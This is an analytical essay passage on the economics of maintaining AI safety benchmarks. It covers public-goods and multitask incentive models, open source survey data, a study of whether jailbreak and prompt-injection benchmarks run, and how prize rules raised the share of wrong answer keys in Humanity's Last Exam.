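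The volunteer is therefore likely to have a high ratio of benefit to cost and a long time to enjoy the result. For example, professors near retirement should be less willing to chair a department than their junior colleagues. Bilodeau and Slivinski find that the most impatient person volunteers first, whereas Bitzer and colleagues find that the most patient person does. The results differ because Bilodeau and Slivinski compare people with the same ratio of benefit to cost, which already includes the discount rate. If two people get the same *yearly* benefit and face the same cost, the more patient one volunteers. With ten years left, a benefit of 2 units a year and a cost of 10, someone who discounts the future at 10% a year is willing to volunteer until about year 3, and someone who discounts it at 5% is willing until after year 4.

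Time horizons are short in much of AI safety. Volunteers at Inspect Evals joined for five weeks at a time, and someone who will leave in a month gains little from a repair whose benefits are spread over two years. This reasoning suggests that maintenance falls to whoever expects to stay longest.

*Volunteering a Public Service*, which tested this kind of waiting game experimentally, found that subjects did not treat the predicted outcome as the obvious way to play. In an experiment by Babcock and colleagues that Kopányi-Peuker describes, groups of three had two minutes in which any member could make an investment that benefited them all. About 84% of the groups made the investment, two-thirds of them at the very last moments, and the other 16% let the time run out.

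### Total, best and weakest effort

So far one volunteer has been enough, or else everyone's hours have simply added up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that the severity of the shortfall depends on how individual efforts combine. Three AI safety jobs fit his categories, though none of them perfectly:

| What counts | Amount of the good | Whose benefit-cost ratio sets the voluntary level | Closest job in AI safety |
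| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total effort | $x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_N$ | The highest | Covering many languages |
| Best effort | $\max(x_1, \dots, x_N)$ | The highest | Finding a new failure |
| Weakest effort | $\min(x_1, \dots, x_N)$ | The lowest | Keeping a test suite reliable |

The shortfall is worse for best-effort goods than for total-effort goods, and milder for weakest-effort goods. When only the best attempt counts, anyone who expects someone else to do better has a reason to stop. People have less reason to slack when the weakest effort counts, because nobody else can make up for it and they suffer the result themselves. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* strongly confirmed this ordering in experiments where subjects took turns contributing.

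A mild shortfall can still leave a poor product. In Varian's model, the person with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level of a weakest-effort good, and that lowest ratio is likely to fall as more people contribute. Adding people therefore makes a weakest-effort system less reliable, although it makes a total-effort system more reliable. The others would often benefit from helping whoever finds the work hardest.

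*Finding a new failure* depends mainly on the best effort. Once one tester has shown that a trick makes a model give dangerous instructions, developers can start work on it, and a second report of the same trick adds little. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, also put the technical problems of making superintelligent AI safe in this category, alongside defence against asteroids. Its article was more hopeful than Hirshleifer's theory would suggest, because a single country may gain enough from such a good to provide it alone. But that hope applied to a world where governments led AI development without racing each other, whereas companies now lead it and are racing. Finding *most* of a model's failures depends more on total effort, since different people look in different places.

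Covering many languages with safety tests depends on total effort, because a Welsh test adds to a Swahili one without replacing it. Each test mainly benefits speakers of its own language, so a volunteer who is keen to write Welsh tests does not fill the gap in Swahili tests. If the purpose is to stop attackers, however, the effort spent on the least-tested language may matter more than the total, because attackers can choose that language.

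Keeping a test suite reliable is mostly a weakest-effort problem, because a wrong answer key or a broken scoring program can spoil a result however careful everyone else has been. This applies more strictly within one benchmark than across a collection, where a faulty test leaves the others intact. Hirshleifer's category also assumes that each person controls one part of the suite, but in open source anyone can propose a repair to anyone's code, so a keen outsider can fix the weakest part. That makes the suite more reliable, but it also brings back the temptation to leave repairs to someone else.

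### One user who gains enough to pay alone

Mancur Olson, whose 1965 book made free-riding central to the study of groups, wrote, "The larger a group is, the further it will fall short" (quoted by Bergstrom and colleagues). The main reply to this pessimism comes from Olson himself, who allowed that a member with enough at stake would pay alone. If one of the 100 users gains £60 from the £50 hour of maintenance, that user will pay for it and the other 99 will benefit for free.

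This reply applies to AI safety where a large organisation needs the product for its own work. The UK AI Security Institute has to test models, and its contract to maintain Inspect Evals also benefits everyone else who uses the collection. An AI developer has a similar reason to pay for tests that help it fix its products, though it may prefer to keep them private. The reply works less well for tests that might delay a developer's own release, or for incident records, which give many future users of AI systems a little protection each. It also fails for languages whose speakers bring in little revenue.

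Even a generous patron stops contributing when another hour would cost it more than it would gain. In the reliability example, replace one of the 100 users with an organisation that gains £10,000 from a working system. It will put in 30 hours, which gives the system a 95% chance of working. That is far better than the 50% chance without a patron, but still short of the efficient 54 hours and 99.5%. The other 99 users would have stopped once the total reached 7 hours, so they now contribute nothing. If the patron leaves, supply falls back to 7 hours at best, and may take time to reach even that level because nobody else has learned how the system works. A patron can reduce this dependence by tying its money to contributions from others, as matching funds do.

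The patron also decides which tests to maintain and how. In Bilodeau and Slivinski's model, people's opinions about how the job should be done don't affect who does it, as long as each person would rather have anyone else do it than do it themselves. Users who dislike the patron's choices will put up with them until the choices are bad enough to justify doing the work themselves.

A second large beneficiary provides some insurance against the first one leaving, but each may wait for the other to pay. Two institutes that would each pay if the other didn't exist are in the volunteer's dilemma with $N = 2$, and if the cost is half the benefit, the job goes undone a quarter of the time. In Varian's model, if the two gain about equally, whichever can commit first to paying nothing leaves the other to pay. They can avoid this by agreeing who will pay for what, which is much easier for two institutes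 than for 100 strangers.

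## Which tasks are left undone

A shortage of effort may affect some tasks more than others. A volunteer with ten spare hours can write new test questions, check old ones or answer users' complaints, and the rewards for these tasks are very different.

### Rewarding one task and not another

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks when it can measure only some of them. One of their examples is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics expect this to make teachers work more on the basic skills in the tests and less on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Similarly, factory workers paid per item may make more items of worse quality, or take less care of shared machines.

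In a simple version of the model, the employer can measure task 1, with some error, but cannot measure task 2 at all. It pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of $\alpha$ for each unit of measured performance. The best bonus is

$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ describe how fast the worker's cost of effort on each task rises, and $C_{12}$ describes how much the cost of further work on one task rises with extra work on the other. $r$ is the worker's risk aversion, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the measurement error.

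The most interesting term is $C_{12}$. Suppose measurement is exact ($\sigma^2 = 0$), with $B_1 = 10$, $B_2 = 8$ and $C_{22} = 2$. The best bonus is 6 if the tasks compete for the worker's time ($C_{12} = 1$) and 14 if doing one task makes the other easier ($C_{12} = -1$). The employer should therefore reward a measurable task less than it is worth when the reward would draw effort away from something else.

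Sometimes the best bonus is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point, so someone on a flat wage will work some hours and divide them as the employer asks. Imagine a benchmark whose value is $\sqrt{wc}$, where $w$ is the hours spent writing questions and $c$ the hours spent checking them. A contributor who happily gives ten hours, half to each task, produces a value of 5. If a sponsor then offers a prize for every new question, the contributor may spend 14 hours writing and none checking, which produces a value of zero. Real benchmarks keep some value when nobody checks them, so the damage is usually smaller.

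For most volunteers, nobody sets $\alpha$. Their rewards come from universities, employers and funders, and the people who run a shared project can't reduce the credit that a university gives for publishing a new benchmark. The flat wage is therefore available only to organisations that employ maintainers. Applied to the life of an evaluation, the model suggests which jobs will go short:

| Job | What outsiders can see | Likely reward |
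| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | The idea, as the paper presents it | Publication and citations |
| Writing tasks and answers | The number of questions and how hard they are | Publication, sometimes prizes |
| Coding | Whether the program runs | Some citations, credit as a contributor |
| Checking | Very little until somebody finds a fault | Little |
| Documentation | Obvious to users, less so to a paper's reviewers | Little |
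| Release | A public event with a date | Publication, credit as a contributor |
| Repair | Many small entries in the project's history | Thanks from users |
| Retirement | Almost nothing | None, and the authors may lose citations |

These entries are judgements about how academic and professional credit works, and some of the problems are less serious than they look. Documentation competes with coding for time, but a programmer who has just finished the code can explain it much faster than a stranger could. $C_{12}$ may well be negative at that point, so a project can reasonably withhold credit for code until its documentation is written. Two years later, the programmer will have forgotten the details and lost this advantage.

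Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend making one person responsible for each task, and grouping the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another. Strong rewards then do no harm in the job with measurable results, while the person who does the checking and repairs gets a flat wage. Inspect Evals came close to this when volunteers earned credit for new evaluations and a paid manager reviewed them.

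### How open source contributors spend their time

The best-known figures on how contributors to free and open source software (FOSS) divide their time come from the *FOSS Contributor Survey 2020*, which the Linux Foundation ran with a laboratory at Harvard. The researchers emailed contributors to the most widely used projects and issued an open invitation. *FOSSコントリビューター調査レポート* (Nagle, Wheeler and colleagues, 2020), the Japanese edition of the survey's report, covers answers from 1,196 people, about half of whom completed the whole questionnaire.

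Respondents reported how they divided their time among eight kinds of work and how they would prefer to divide it. They wanted to spend less time on housekeeping, such as project maintenance, administration and bug reports, and more on new code and ideas for features. Security issues took 2.27% of their time on average, and they wanted to increase this by only 0.06 percentage points. For someone who contributes ten hours a week, this would mean adding about 22 seconds to the 14 minutes spent on security.

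The exact numbers are doubtful. The Japanese translators point out that the report's own appendix gives 2.83% and 0.43 points, which would raise the extra time to about two and a half minutes. *FOSS Security, and Transparency at the Linux Foundation* (2021), a blog post, reports a failed attempt to reproduce the published figures from the survey data. On either set of figures, contributors wanted to spend very little extra time on security work.

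A small share of time spent on security may be enough, and programmers who write secure code from the start may have counted those hours as new code. The respondents' requests for help are better evidence of a shortage, because they show that contributors valued security work but wanted somebody else to do it. When Nagle and colleagues asked what outside help would be most useful, popular answers included fixes for bugs and security flaws, free security audits, and easy ways to add security tools to a project's automatic tests.

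Volunteers leave security work undone partly because it bores them. One respondent described it as a soul-destroying chore best left to lawyers and people obsessed with procedure. Volunteers may also lack the skills, since 86% of respondents had formal training in software development but only 40% had any in developing *secure* software. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model leaves out boredom because it assumes that workers don't care how they divide the hours they enjoy working among different tasks. Volunteers do care, so they can end up putting more effort into interesting tasks even if nobody rewards them for it.

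Documentation has a similar problem. In GitHub's Open Source Survey of 2017, 93% of respondents had come across incomplete or outdated documentation, and 60% of contributors said they rarely or never worked on it.

Paid contributors in the 2020 survey spent much more time on administration than unpaid ones, but hardly any more on security. Nagle and colleagues doubt that simply offering contributors money for security work would change much. Surveys by Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers, are more encouraging. In its 2021 survey of nearly 400 maintainers, which Grams (2021) describes in *Finding #6*, volunteers spent 29% of their time on new code and paid maintainers 21%. The paid group did more reviewing and bug fixing. Grams suggests that paid maintainers tend to run larger projects, whose users demand more of their time, so the difference may not come from the pay. Help Net Security's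 *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security* reports that a later survey by Tidelift, which has an obvious interest in the result, found paid maintainers 55% more likely to carry out important security and maintenance practices.

### Whether safety benchmarks run

In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to run AI safety researchers' code to see what the researchers had left undone. They looked for every benchmark on jailbreaks (ways to make a model break its safety rules), prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact). The search covered 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to 1 November 2024. They found 31 benchmarks and compared them with 382 other papers on the same subjects.

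Two doctoral researchers, one junior and one senior, separately followed the instructions for each benchmark on a powerful server. They gave up if they could not get the code running within four hours, and the study used the better of their two results. The manual testing took more than 220 hours. Converted from percentages to numbers of benchmarks, the results were:

| Result | Benchmarks | Share |
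| --- | --- | --- |
| Ran without changes to the code | 12 | 39% |
| Ran after the testers changed something | 9 | 29% |
| Did not run | 3 | 10% |
| Had no public code to run | 7 | 23% |

Chu and colleagues write that 61% of the benchmark repositories (the public folders that hold the code and data) need modification, but that figure includes the benchmarks without code. Of the 24 that had code, half ran unmodified and all but three ran eventually. Debugging and running a working benchmark still took about two hours on average. Only five of the 31 benchmarks (16%) had flawless installation guides, and another 45% had guides with faults that the testers had to work around.

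The most common problems were mismatched software versions and file locations that didn't exist. Versions can become mismatched after release as other software changes, but a file location that exists only on the author's computer was wrong from the start, and anyone who tried the code on a second machine would have noticed. The two testers sometimes fixed the same fault in quite different ways, so researchers who report scores on the same benchmark may have run slightly different tests without knowing it.

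Only two of the 31 benchmarks (6%) had suitable ethical guidance in their repositories. Chu and colleagues looked closely at JailbreakBench, a widely cited collection of jailbreaks. Its files contained 1,803 responses from four models, of which 940 were marked as successful jailbreaks. These included phishing instructions and defamatory articles, which anybody could download in plain text with no warning about their use. The accompanying paper did discuss ethics, as did most of the others. The multitask model would predict this difference between papers and repositories, because reviewers read the paper and may never open the repository.

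A warning would take minutes to write, so difficulty is unlikely to be why it is missing. But a warning would do little to stop an attacker. Restricting access would do more, but it takes work to administer and makes it harder for other researchers to check the results.

Code quality, the share of benchmarks that ran and the share with ethical guidance did not improve significantly over the two years. Installation guides became more common, but only because one of the two benchmarks from early 2023 had lacked one. The test could easily have missed a moderate improvement, since it compared groups of 2, 9, 16 and 3 benchmarks from successive half-years. Benchmarks released since November 2024 may also be better.

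### What citations reward

Chu and colleagues then compared the benchmarks' citations per day with the quality of their code. Citations did not correlate significantly with automatic measures of coding style and maintainability. They correlated strongly (0.71) with the most prominent author's h-index, a measure of how many highly cited papers a person has, but prominent authors did not write significantly better code.

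Benchmarks whose code ran also had more citations than papers with no accessible code. Citations did not differ significantly between benchmarks whose code worked immediately and those whose code needed repairs. An author who hopes for citations therefore has some reason to publish code that runs, but no proven reason to make sure it runs without repairs.

Chu and colleagues blame academic incentives. Reviewers don't assess the code and citation counts don't measure its quality, so authors lose nothing by neglecting it. The neglect harms users, who are often junior researchers with little say in how the system works. Chu and colleagues add that the libraries the code depends on change quickly and academic grants are short, so even willing authors would find it hard to keep up.

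But they also found that benchmark authors maintained their code better than other authors did. Repositories were accessible for 87% of the benchmark papers and 44% of the others. A randomly chosen benchmark repository has more recorded changes than a randomly chosen repository from the other papers about 69% of the time. Benchmark repositories also had more frequent changes and slightly better coding style. Benchmark authors seemed to reply to users faster, though that result often disappeared when the researchers left out a single benchmark.

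Benchmark authors were more active, likely because a benchmark earns much of its credit by being useful to other people, which gives its authors a reason to keep it working. If so, authors are better rewarded for repairing benchmarks than for repairing most research code. But the benchmark authors' latest changes were not significantly more recent than the others', so their greater activity may not have lasted longer.

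None of these correlations establishes a cause. Prominent researchers may attract citations because of their names or because they choose better questions, and the study didn't measure scientific quality, so it couldn't separate the two. Careful researchers may also write both better papers and code that runs. A citation doesn't prove that anyone used the benchmark. The incentive explanation fits the results, but testing it directly would require a change in the rewards, such as a conference starting to require working code.

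### Languages, risks and settings

Contributors also neglect whole subjects. According to *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a systematic review of open datasets for testing and improving the safety of language models, most of these datasets come from academics, and their number and variety are growing. But few are in languages other than English, and few contain the kind of requests people make in ordinary use.

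The review also finds that the tests developers report when they release a model, and those in popular benchmarks, draw on only a small fraction of the available datasets, and that different developers choose different ones. People get much more credit for creating a dataset than for comparing existing ones and getting the best into regular use, so the supply of new datasets can grow while the number that developers use stays small.

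In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked for neglected risks in 9,439 papers on generative AI, of which 1,178 were about safety and reliability. The papers came from five leading AI companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The researchers searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight areas they considered high-risk, and split credit for joint papers by each institution's share of the authors.

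| Area | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |
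| *All generative AI papers* | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |

Together, these areas accounted for 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. They are less neglected than those figures make them look, because the figures are shares of all generative AI research, and safety work of every kind made up only 16% and 12%. But the counts are too high in one way, because only 26% of the medical papers, roughly 16 from 11 institutions in just over five years, were about safety or reliability. On the other hand, keyword searches miss papers that use other words.

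Companies wrote nearly as many papers as universities about factual and coding errors, which annoy customers, but far fewer about misinformation, which mostly harms other people. This is what one would expect if commercial interests guided their choice of subjects. However, published papers are an imperfect guide to the work companies do, because companies may study a risk and keep the results private. Such work still doesn't supply the public good.

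Researchers mostly test models before release, but many harms depend on how people use a product over time. Strauss and colleagues asked two language models to sort the papers on testing and evaluation, and only about 15–35% dealt substantially with systems in use. The proportions were similar for companies and universities. Only four papers in the collection covered the moderation and filtering around a model in a finished product, and none covered addiction to AI systems or emotional relationships with them.

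Strauss and colleagues attribute part of this pattern to a belief that the most serious dangers come from the model itself, especially from highly autonomous future systems. People who hold that belief may think the current division of effort is about right. A count of papers can show where researchers put their effort, but calling a subject neglected also requires a judgment about how much it matters.

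### Incentives, difficulty and access

One way to tell why a task is neglected is to look for someone who has the skill, money and data to do it but doesn't. AI companies have detailed records of how people use their products and the staff to analyse them, yet they publish little about persuasion or misinformation. Strauss and colleagues argue that such findings could expose the companies to lawsuits or hurt sales. This neglect is a problem of incentives, as is the missing warning in a folder of harmful text.

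University researchers face a different obstacle, because they can't see the companies' records. They have to work from incident databases, public tests and the few collections of conversations that have been made public, many of them old or heavily summarised. More academic credit wouldn't give them access to the rest. They could still fill some gaps without it. For example, they can recruit participants for an experiment on whether a model persuades people, but dependence that develops over months of private use would be much harder to study.

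Other tasks are neglected because they are expensive or difficult. Many contributors to Inspect Evals tested only a sample of the questions because running the full set cost too much, and better recognition wouldn't have given them the money to run it. Security work requires training that most open source contributors lack.

The shortage of tests in languages other than English is harder to classify. Writing a good safety test in Swahili takes a fluent speaker who knows which requests would be dangerous or offensive locally, since a literal translation from English may miss them. Such people may be scarce in AI safety, or they may be available but have no reason to volunteer. Offering speakers a market wage would help show which is true. If good tests soon appeared, the obstacle was pay. If not, the field would need to train people first.

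## How rewards shape the quality of test questions

Rewards affect what people produce as well as how much. Whoever offers a reward has to decide what qualifies for it, and contributors then produce work that meets those criteria.

In May 2016, without warning, GitHub removed a small reward from users' profiles, the "streak", which counted the days in a row on which they had contributed something. The sudden change allowed an unusually clean test of the reward's effect. *How Gamification Affects Software Developers* (Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs, 2021) compared behaviour before and after the removal and found that long streaks became less common, people did less at weekends, and there were fewer days on which someone made exactly one contribution. Correcting a comma had extended a streak as much as eight hours of programming, so people with long streaks had a reason to make trivial contributions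 on busy days. The study measured activity rather than the quality of the code, and some of the lost weekend work may have been useful.

Hacktoberfest, an annual open source event run by the hosting company DigitalOcean, offered a reward in 2020 that had a similar effect. DigitalOcean promised a T-shirt to people who made four pull requests, and maintainers received a flood of worthless proposals, many of which only added a few words to a project's description. Within days, DigitalOcean changed the rules to count pull requests only in projects that had chosen to take part.

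Maintainers could see at a glance that these contributions were trivial. A wrong answer to a doctoral-level question is much harder to spot.

### Prizes for questions that models fail

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers. It measures capability rather than safety, though its organisers hope policymakers will use it to judge how fast AI is advancing. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, published in 2026, the two organisations and the HLE Contributors Consortium describe how the organisers obtained questions from nearly 1,000 people at more than 500 institutions.

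The $500,000 prize pool paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Most accepted questions won no money, so authorship was the only reward for them, and a second accepted question earned a contributor no further authorship.

Contributors could also show an award to employers and peers. Garretson (2025), in *Award for Biology Question in Humanity's Last Exam*, announced one on a personal website. Readers of such an announcement learn that the organisers thought highly of the question, but few could tell whether its answer is right, so acceptance is the only sign of quality most outsiders can see.

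Before anyone could submit a question, the website tested it on several leading models of the time: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two more versions of o1 if the question had no image. A question with a typed answer passed only if every model got it wrong, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess. Contributors could revise questions that failed and try again. The website logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 passed and went to human reviewers.

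The reviewers had graduate degrees in their subjects. In the first round, one to three of them graded each question and suggested improvements. In the second round, organisers and reviewers approved the best questions for the public exam or for a private set. Scale Labs uses the private questions to check whether models have overfitted to the public ones, meaning that they do well on those without a matching improvement on new questions.

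Reviewers for *Humanity's Last Exam* could skip a full check of a contributor's solution if it would take more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Many of the problems would take an expert far longer than that, so the correctness of the answer key depended largely on the contributors, who hoped to win prizes.

The rule also let contributors choose how to stump the models, whether with a deep problem or an obscure fact. One sample question asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and the guidelines explicitly allowed trivia and local customs. Mathematics made up 41% of the exam and engineering 4%, perhaps because hard questions with short, definite answers are easier to write in mathematics.

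### Why the rule concentrates errors

A wrong answer key is one of the easiest ways to defeat a model, and a contributor can supply one by accident. Suppose that honest contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys, and that the exam keeps only the questions on which the models fail to match the key. The models match the key on 80% of the 950 sound questions, which leaves 190. They can match a wrong key only by making the same mistake as the contributor. If they do so 2% of the time, 49 of the 50 faulty questions remain. The exam then has 239 questions, of which 49 (20.5%) are faulty, about four times the 5% error rate among the submissions.

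In general, if a share $e$ of submissions have wrong keys, and models match the key on a share $s$ of sound questions and $w$ of faulty ones, the faulty share of the survivors is

$$f=\frac{e(1-w)}{e(1-w)+(1-e)(1-s)}$$

With $w$ still at 2%, this gives:

| Wrong keys among submissions | Faulty survivors if models match 50% of sound keys | If they match 80% | If they match 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
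| 1% | 1.9% | 4.7% | 16.5% |
| 5% | 9.4% | 20.5% | 50.8% |
| 10% | 17.9% | 35.3% | 68.5% |

The rule therefore does more damage as models improve. If a model answers almost every sound question correctly, the rule removes almost all of them and leaves the questions on which the model is right and the key is wrong. Testing each question on six models adds to the problem, because a sound question has to survive six attempts to answer it. Allowing people to try again also adds to it, because a contributor with a correct key may have to rewrite a question many times or give up, while one who has made a mistake will probably pass the first time.

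Reviewers can undo much of this if they find the wrong answer keys. In the example, catching half of them would reduce the faulty share to 11%, and catching nine in ten would reduce it to 2.5%. But finding a wrong key usually requires solving the problem, and under the five-minute limit reviewers didn't have to do that if it would take longer.

A different rule would have rewarded correct answer keys. GPQA Diamond, for example, kept a question only if both expert checkers' answers matched its key. A question with a wrong key tends to fail that test, because both experts would have to make the same mistake to match it. The drawback is that experts must solve every question, including those the project later discards.

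In November 2026, Google DeepMind began offering a reward for finding model failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) presents 544 easy prompts, chosen partly for "shock value", meaning that people would be surprised to see a leading model get them wrong. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that a three-week public contest offers $50,000 in prizes for more tasks that leading models get wrong. The five best models already answer 96% to 98% of the existing prompts correctly on a single attempt. If they did as well on sound contest entries, and 0.5% of entries had wrong answer keys, about 14% of the entries that a model appeared to fail would be faulty.

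Easy questions at least take little effort to check. One published question is how many coffee mugs "in the forefront" of a picture have no steam rising from them. Anyone can count the mugs, although people may disagree about which ones are in the forefront.

### How many answers are wrong

FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, estimated in July 2025 that published research contradicted the answers to 29% (± 3.7 percentage points) of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

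The organisers had already tried several times to remove errors. Before release, they recruited students from leading American universities to solve two samples of 200 questions in full (the preprint gives 300). They used the first sample to identify common faults, and removed or revised similar questions before drawing the second. After release, they ran a "bug bounty", which rewards people for reporting faults. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* records that the bounty ended on 21 March 2025 and that the organisers removed every correctly reported error. They also removed questions whose answers were easy to find on the web.

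A bounty pays people to check answers, which the original prizes did not. But this one lasted two months at most, and FutureHouse published its error estimate almost four months after the bounty closed. Either the bounty missed a large share of the errors or FutureHouse was counting something else.

The organisers argue for the second explanation in their *Nature* paper. They estimate that experts disagree with the answer key on 15.4% of questions in the whole public exam and about 18% in a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions. Several reviewers checked each question in that sample, and its author could respond. The 18% figure would have been 25% if one reviewer's dissent had been enough to count against a question. Reviewers sometimes missed a decades-old paper that supported the answer, and some contributors had based questions on their own laboratory work, which outsiders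 can't easily look up. Other reviewers rejected an answer because they could find no source for it, although the question asked only for the most plausible option.

This reply explains most of the gap between 18% and 29%. Counting single dissents accounts for seven of the 11 points, and the other four are close to FutureHouse's margin of error. The reply is weaker as a defence of the exam, because the same paper says every question has an unambiguous and easily verifiable answer. If an expert with time to study a question still disputes the answer key, the answer may be right, but it is not easy to verify. The people who settled disputes before release also included the question writers, who had prizes and co-authorship at stake.

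Even by the lowest estimate, experts disputed the answer keys of almost twice as many questions as OpenAI's o1 answered "correctly" at launch, when it scored 8.0%. o1 scored low partly because it was one of the models that every question had to stump. Because of the disputed keys and this selection of questions, the launch results were weak evidence of how far models were from expert level.

The audits also don't imply that the contributors were careless. If models match 80% of sound keys and 2% of faulty ones, as in the invented example, and reviewers catch no errors, the selection rule would turn an error rate of about 4% to 8% among submitted questions into 15.4% to 29% among those selected.

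### A repair by a model developer

The most extensive repair came in 2026 from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, sorted all 2,500 questions into three groups:

| Verdict | Questions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound as released | 668 | 27% |
| Revised, then approved | 1,143 | 46% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 28% |

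These figures make the exam look worse than it was. Many of the 1,143 revisions corrected only the contributor's explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. The uncertain group includes questions that nobody showed to be wrong, because the team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science.

The change in scores better indicates how many faults mattered. Models gained 30 to 40 points on questions whose wording or answer had changed, and typically 7 to 10 points on the full set of questions without images. Dividing the second gain by the first suggests that the team changed the wording or answer of about a quarter of the questions.

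Some of the mistakes were plain. One question described a patient with complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements, and the answer key placed the damage in the wrong part of the brainstem. Another concerned a technique in which one model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects it, and asked how often the second should accept the draft if the two models were identical. The original answer was below 100%, because computer chips round numbers in slightly different ways, and the revised answer is 100%. A contributor could defend the original answer on practical grounds. Expert disagreement is a less convincing explanation for invalid answers in mathematics, the exam's largest subject. The reviewers judged that 36.8% of the mathematics questions that did not pass the first check had invalid answers.

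Alibaba's role fits the theory that a user with enough at stake will pay for a public good alone. It also creates a conflict of interest, since the company was correcting an exam that its own models take. The scores show no sign of favouritism. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points, which is slightly below average:

| Model | Original score | Revised score | Original calibration error | Revised calibration error |
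| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 56 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 40 | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 45 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 55 | 46 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 66 | 57 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 56 | 46 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 73 | 63 |

(*Calibration error* measures how far a model's stated confidence differs from how often it is right. Lower is better.)

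A bias in favour of models in general is more likely. Zhai and colleagues used models to flag suspicious questions and suggest repairs, although human experts made the final decisions. A question that every strong model failed could trigger another review. A wrong answer key that matched the models' answers would be less likely to be flagged, so the process was probably better at finding errors that lowered scores than errors that raised them. Some of the 7 to 10 points may come from this imbalance.

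The repaired answer key broke a tie between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking but otherwise left the order of the models unchanged. People who used the original exam to rank models were therefore not badly misled, at least among these seven. The errors matter more to anyone who uses the score to measure how close AI is to expert knowledge.

Wrong answer keys also limit how high a model can score. If 15% of the keys are wrong, a perfect model should get about 85%. Models are still some way below that. The highest score in the *Humanity's Last Exam* ranking by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, is 55.5% for Claude Fable 5, followed by 54.9% for Claude Opus 5. When the exam launched, the best model scored 8.5%.

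The exam now has five versions: the original, the FutureHouse subset, HLE-Verified, HLE-Diamond and the announced HLE-Rolling, which the organisers intend to keep correcting and extending. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original as a legacy test and uses the 1,000-question HLE-Diamond instead. Correcting the answer key raised scores by about seven points, roughly the gap between the first and third models in the table, so a score on "Humanity's Last Exam" means little unless the version is named.

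### Safety scores as signals

Organisations send signals too. An AI company that reports progress on a safety benchmark may reassure customers and regulators, and a research group that publishes a benchmark may impress funders. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argued that such progress is often general improvement in AI capabilities presented as safety progress. Several of them also helped to organise Humanity's Last Exam.

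Researchers calculated an overall capability score for each of dozens of models from ordinary capability tests, then measured how closely that score tracked the models' results on safety benchmarks. On many benchmarks, including widely used tests of ethical knowledge and truthfulness, more capable models did better almost automatically. A developer could therefore report a gain in safety, with accurate numbers, after doing nothing except training a larger model. Some measures of bias, however, had little connection with capability, and on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models looked more dangerous.

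A safety benchmark may be useful even if its scores correlate strongly with general capability. A model that knows more may really tell fewer falsehoods, which is good for its users. The companies with the most computing power may also do the most safety training, in which case the two scores would rise together even if safety training made the models safer. The correlation is more useful for deciding where effort is needed. If a safety score rises whenever models improve, commercial competition will raise it anyway, and volunteers can do more good elsewhere.

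Later results from Humanity's Last Exam suggest that safety and capability measures are hard to separate. Calibration error is relevant to safety because people may act on a confident wrong answer. Across the seven models in Zhai and colleagues' results table, it has a correlation of about −0.7 with accuracy on the original exam, so the more accurate models also tended to be better calibrated. This is partly arithmetic on an exam this hard, because if an overconfident model gets more answers right and its confidence stays the same, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy shrinks. Correcting the answer key had the same effect, lowering GPT-5.2's calibration error from 45 to 36 without any change to the model.

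Calibration error still adds information. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had almost equal accuracy on the original exam, but their calibration errors were 56 and 40. A company could get credit for improving its model's calibration if readers compared models of similar accuracy.

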